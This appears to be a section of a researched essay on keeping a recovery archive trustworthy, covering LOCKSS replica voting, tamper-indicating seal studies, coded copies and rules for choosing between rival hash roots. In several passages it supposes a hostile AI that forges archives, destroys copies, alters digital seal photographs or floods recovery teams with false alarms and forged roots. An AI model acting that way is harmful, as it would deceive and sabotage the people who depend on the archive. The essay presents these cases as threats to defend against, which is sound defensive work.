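If a tape drive reports errors at the failing chunks, decay is the likely cause. If it reads them without errors, the data probably changed before the drive wrote it. An attacker could have changed it, but so could faulty memory in the computer that made the copy.

Where decay strikes also depends on the physical layout of the storage, so a scratch on a film damages neighbouring frames whatever they contain. Tampering is more likely to target particular files, for instance by changing a login program and nothing around it.

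Comparing replicas gives the best evidence. Maniatis and colleagues point out that random damage is "incoherent" (it differs from copy to copy), whereas an attacker who wants to change the accepted version has to make the same change in many copies. If two replicas have exactly the same wrong chunk, either somebody altered both or one is a copy of the other.

The size of a change shows little about its cause. If a 1 KiB chunk doesn't match its hash, a computer can test almost at once whether a single wrong bit explains the mismatch, by flipping each of the chunk's 8,192 bits separately. Even a one-bit change might be an attack. On PCs, the instructions "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" can differ by a single bit, and swapping them could make a program accept every wrong password.

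The team can repair a chunk from another replica without knowing what damaged it, but the cause still matters because someone who tampered with the archive may also have reached the checking machine and the paper root in the same room.

### How LOCKSS copies vote

In LOCKSS, short for "Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", libraries' computers regularly compare their copies of a journal and vote on which version is correct. They have to vote because publishers usually don't sign their journals or list the files in them, so there is no trusted record to check the copies against.

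Maniatis and colleagues designed the voting to resist an attacker with unlimited computing power and as many false identities as needed. The attacker can instantly take over every computer that shares a software flaw, and keeps perfect copies of both the genuine journal and the false one. The other computers can't tell which voters the attacker controls.

In the simulated version, a computer calls a poll by inviting 20 others, chosen at random from a list, and needs at least ten valid votes. Each voter calculates a new hash of its own copy. If at most three voters disagree with the computer that called the poll, it keeps its copy. If at most three agree, it fetches a replacement from one of the others and counts the votes again. Any result in between sets off an alarm that people have to investigate.

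An attacker who wants to avoid the alarm has to vote honestly until a poll happens to include no more than three honest voters. To make such polls rarer, each computer regularly adds to its list some "friends", which are computers run by organisations its operator knows.

The simulations used 1,000 computers and gave the attacker up to 20 years to prepare and ten to attack. The researchers counted damage as irrecoverable if more than half the copies were bad or under the attacker's control. When friends equal to 10% of the list joined after each successful poll, irrecoverable damage never occurred if the attacker started with 34% of the computers or fewer. If the attacker started with more than 34%, up to the tested maximum of 40%, it occurred in at most 12% of runs. When friends equal to only 4% of the list joined, irrecoverable damage first appeared when the attacker started with about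 23% of the computers.

The system was much weaker against an attacker who only wanted to stop the voting. About 60 machines sending constant requests could prevent all 1,000 computers from completing polls. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* reports later defences that withstood such attacks for two years, provided the computers had enough spare capacity. Maniatis and colleagues hadn't shown that their simulated attacker used the best strategy, and a hostile AI might find a better one.

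### When people carry the votes

People who trust the printed root can accept a single replica that matches it, even if a hundred others don't. They need to vote only if they no longer know which root is genuine.

Offline replicas are harder to attack than LOCKSS computers, but nobody checks them every three months, so damage can build up. If each copy had a 1 in 200 chance of an undetected error each year, as in the LOCKSS tests, about 10% of copies would have one after twenty years.

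The root is public, so a custodian asked to vote could read it from a card without examining the archive. CLOCKSS, a preservation network that uses LOCKSS software, prevents its computers from taking a similar shortcut. The computer calling a poll sends each voter a new random number. The voter adds one of its own and puts both in front of the data before hashing it. The voter can't reuse an old hash, so it has to read its copy again.

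Custodians can do the same by telephone. The caller rolls dice to get a random number, and both people put that number in front of every chunk and calculate a new root. If the results match, they almost certainly hold the same data. With film, this takes each of them about thirteen hours. However, a dishonest custodian could keep a genuine copy for answering calls and send out a forged one, so the caller must also check the copy that arrives.

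### What physical seals can show

A seal on the archive's case is meant to show whether somebody has opened the case, but it doesn't keep anyone out. An attacker defeats a seal by opening and reclosing it, or by replacing it, without the inspector noticing.

Seals are usually easy to defeat. Johnston reports in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006) that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory defeated all 244 designs it studied in detail, including 46 in use for nuclear safeguards. One person with basic tools needed an average of 1.4 minutes, and half the designs took 43 seconds or less. Expensive seals were hardly better, with each extra dollar adding about 0.3 seconds. The team, by then at Argonne National Laboratory, presented the same results at the hacker conference ShmooCon in 2010. In an earlier study, *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia considered using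 seals to protect computers and storage media, and defeated all 94 they tested.

Some reported seal defeats are better supported than others. Johnston's team confirmed only 7% of its 393 attacks in rigorous blind tests with real users or inspectors, and relied entirely on its own judgement for 34% (Johnston, 2006, *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*). But even experts can miss tampering. When the team asked 72 tamper-detection experts which food and drug packages a student had opened, the experts did no better than chance.

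About 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, often a change in how people inspected the seal. For example, many inspectors had no genuine seal to compare with the one they were checking.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) records what makes each seal unique so that it can detect counterfeits. Since the 1960s, its inspectors have used a small metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Before a seal leaves headquarters, staff add random scratches and solder to the inside and photograph it, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Inspectors later cut the seal off and send it back for comparison. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* describes a newer seal that inspectors can check on site against three reference photographs.

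The older method suits a recovery archive better because the new one relies on digital photographs and a special reader, which an AI might alter. The makers can cover the case screws with glitter nail polish, photograph the flake pattern, and give prints to several custodians. They should do the same for the checking machine.

Ageing can also make an untouched seal look suspicious. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that turns black when air gets inside. After three or four months at room temperature, some of the prototypes had darkened enough that an inspector could have suspected tampering.

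If the seal is broken but a trusted checker computes a root that matches the printed one, the archive's data are unchanged. If the seal is intact but the roots don't match, the team still has to find out why. Seals are more useful for things that people can't hash, such as the checking machine. For nuclear material that is hard to reach, the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes using two independent devices that can't fail in the same way, such as a seal and a camera.

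### Destroying copies and spreading doubt

A hostile AI that can't forge an archive may try to destroy every copy. If each copy has an independent 90% chance of being destroyed, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 copies survives, and a 99.5% chance that at least one of 50 does. Copies in one building or under one custodian's control are not independent.

The makers could instead divide the archive into 20 coded pieces, any ten of which can rebuild it. These take up only as much space as two full copies, but they are safer only if most of them survive:

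| Chance that each copy or piece survives | Two full copies | Twenty pieces, any ten needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | More than 99.9999% |
| 10% | 19% | About 1 in 140,000 |

The pieces suit ordinary accidents, but full copies are better against an attacker who may destroy nearly everything. A full copy also helps people who can't travel to nine other sites.

A hostile AI may find it easier to make people distrust the archive than to destroy it. *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston and Garcia, 2002) describes burglars who shake a bank's windows every night until the police stop responding to the alarm, then break in. Maniatis and colleagues simulated a similar "nuisance" attacker. With only a few computers, the attacker took about six months to cause one false alarm, because it had to wait for other computers to call polls. An AI that can message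 recovery teams could send hundreds of false alarms in an hour.

Teams can agree to ignore any report of tampering that doesn't identify a chunk. If a report does identify one, they can test that chunk in their own copy within seconds. If it passes, the damage is somewhere else. Similarly, anyone who claims they can produce SHA-256 collisions can prove it by publishing one.

### Deciding between rival roots

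An AI could also distribute pages with a false root, so that people find two roots and don't know which to believe. They should look first for evidence that is hard to fake afterwards, such as a bound newspaper from before the AI existed. If they find none, they may have to count copies.

Suppose a third of the paper copies are forged, and all the forgeries show the same false root. A team picks ten copies at random from a large number. The table compares three rules.

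| Copies that must agree | Accepts the false root | Accepts the genuine root | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 7.7% | 78.7% | 13.7% |
| 7 of 10 | 2.0% | 55.9% | 42.1% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.04% | 10.4% | 89.6% |

Requiring seven of ten, the threshold LOCKSS uses for ten votes, is a reasonable compromise because an undecided team can keep looking for evidence. No rule helps if the AI can add as many pages as it likes. If half the copies were forged, a team using the 7-of-10 rule would be equally likely to accept either root. People should count only copies with a known history, such as those listed in a library's old accession records.

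The makers can prevent this flooding by naming custodians in advance, for example five institutions of which three must agree. As with the keyholders' 3-of-5 rule, the risk of a false result is below 1% if each custodian has an independent 10% chance of being compromised. If that chance is one in three, the risk rises to 21%, higher than for any rule in the table. Named custodians also face the same threats and deception as keyholders. CLOCKSS relies on a closed membership, with 12 known computers when it described its setup, while LOCKSS mixes friends with strangers.

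A mixture is probably best here too. The team could ask the named custodians, check ten old copies chosen at random, and accept a root only if both methods favour it. The makers should print this rule beside the root, because people who choose a rule after seeing the votes may pick the one that gives the answer they want.

### The cost of rejecting a good archive

A stricter rule accepts fewer forgeries but rejects more genuine archives. Johnston and Garcia describe the same trade-off for seals, and consider both errors about equally bad in most uses.

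People who expect forgeries may also mistake genuine seals for fakes. In one of the Los Alamos tests, volunteers compared clay seal impressions with an original and were wrong nearly a third of the time. They called too many of the impressions fake, although the researchers had told them that counterfeits were a small minority. A recovery team that expects a hostile AI may make the same mistake.

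Let *p* be the probability that the archive is forged, *F* the harm from installing a forgery and *R* the harm from going without a genuine archive. Using the archive is better if *pF* is less than (1 − *p*)*R*, that is, if *p* is below *R*/(*R* + *F*). If installing a forgery would be ten times as harmful as going without a genuine archive, the team should use the archive only if the probability of forgery is below about 9%.

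The team can raise that limit by using the archive in ways that make a forgery less harmful. On an isolated machine that controls nothing important, a forged compiler might do no more harm than having no compiler, and the limit would then be 50%. The team can also read the manuals and study the circuit designs before running any of the software.

If the team still rejects the archive, it should label the copy and put it back in storage, because somebody may later find a newspaper that shows the root was genuine.
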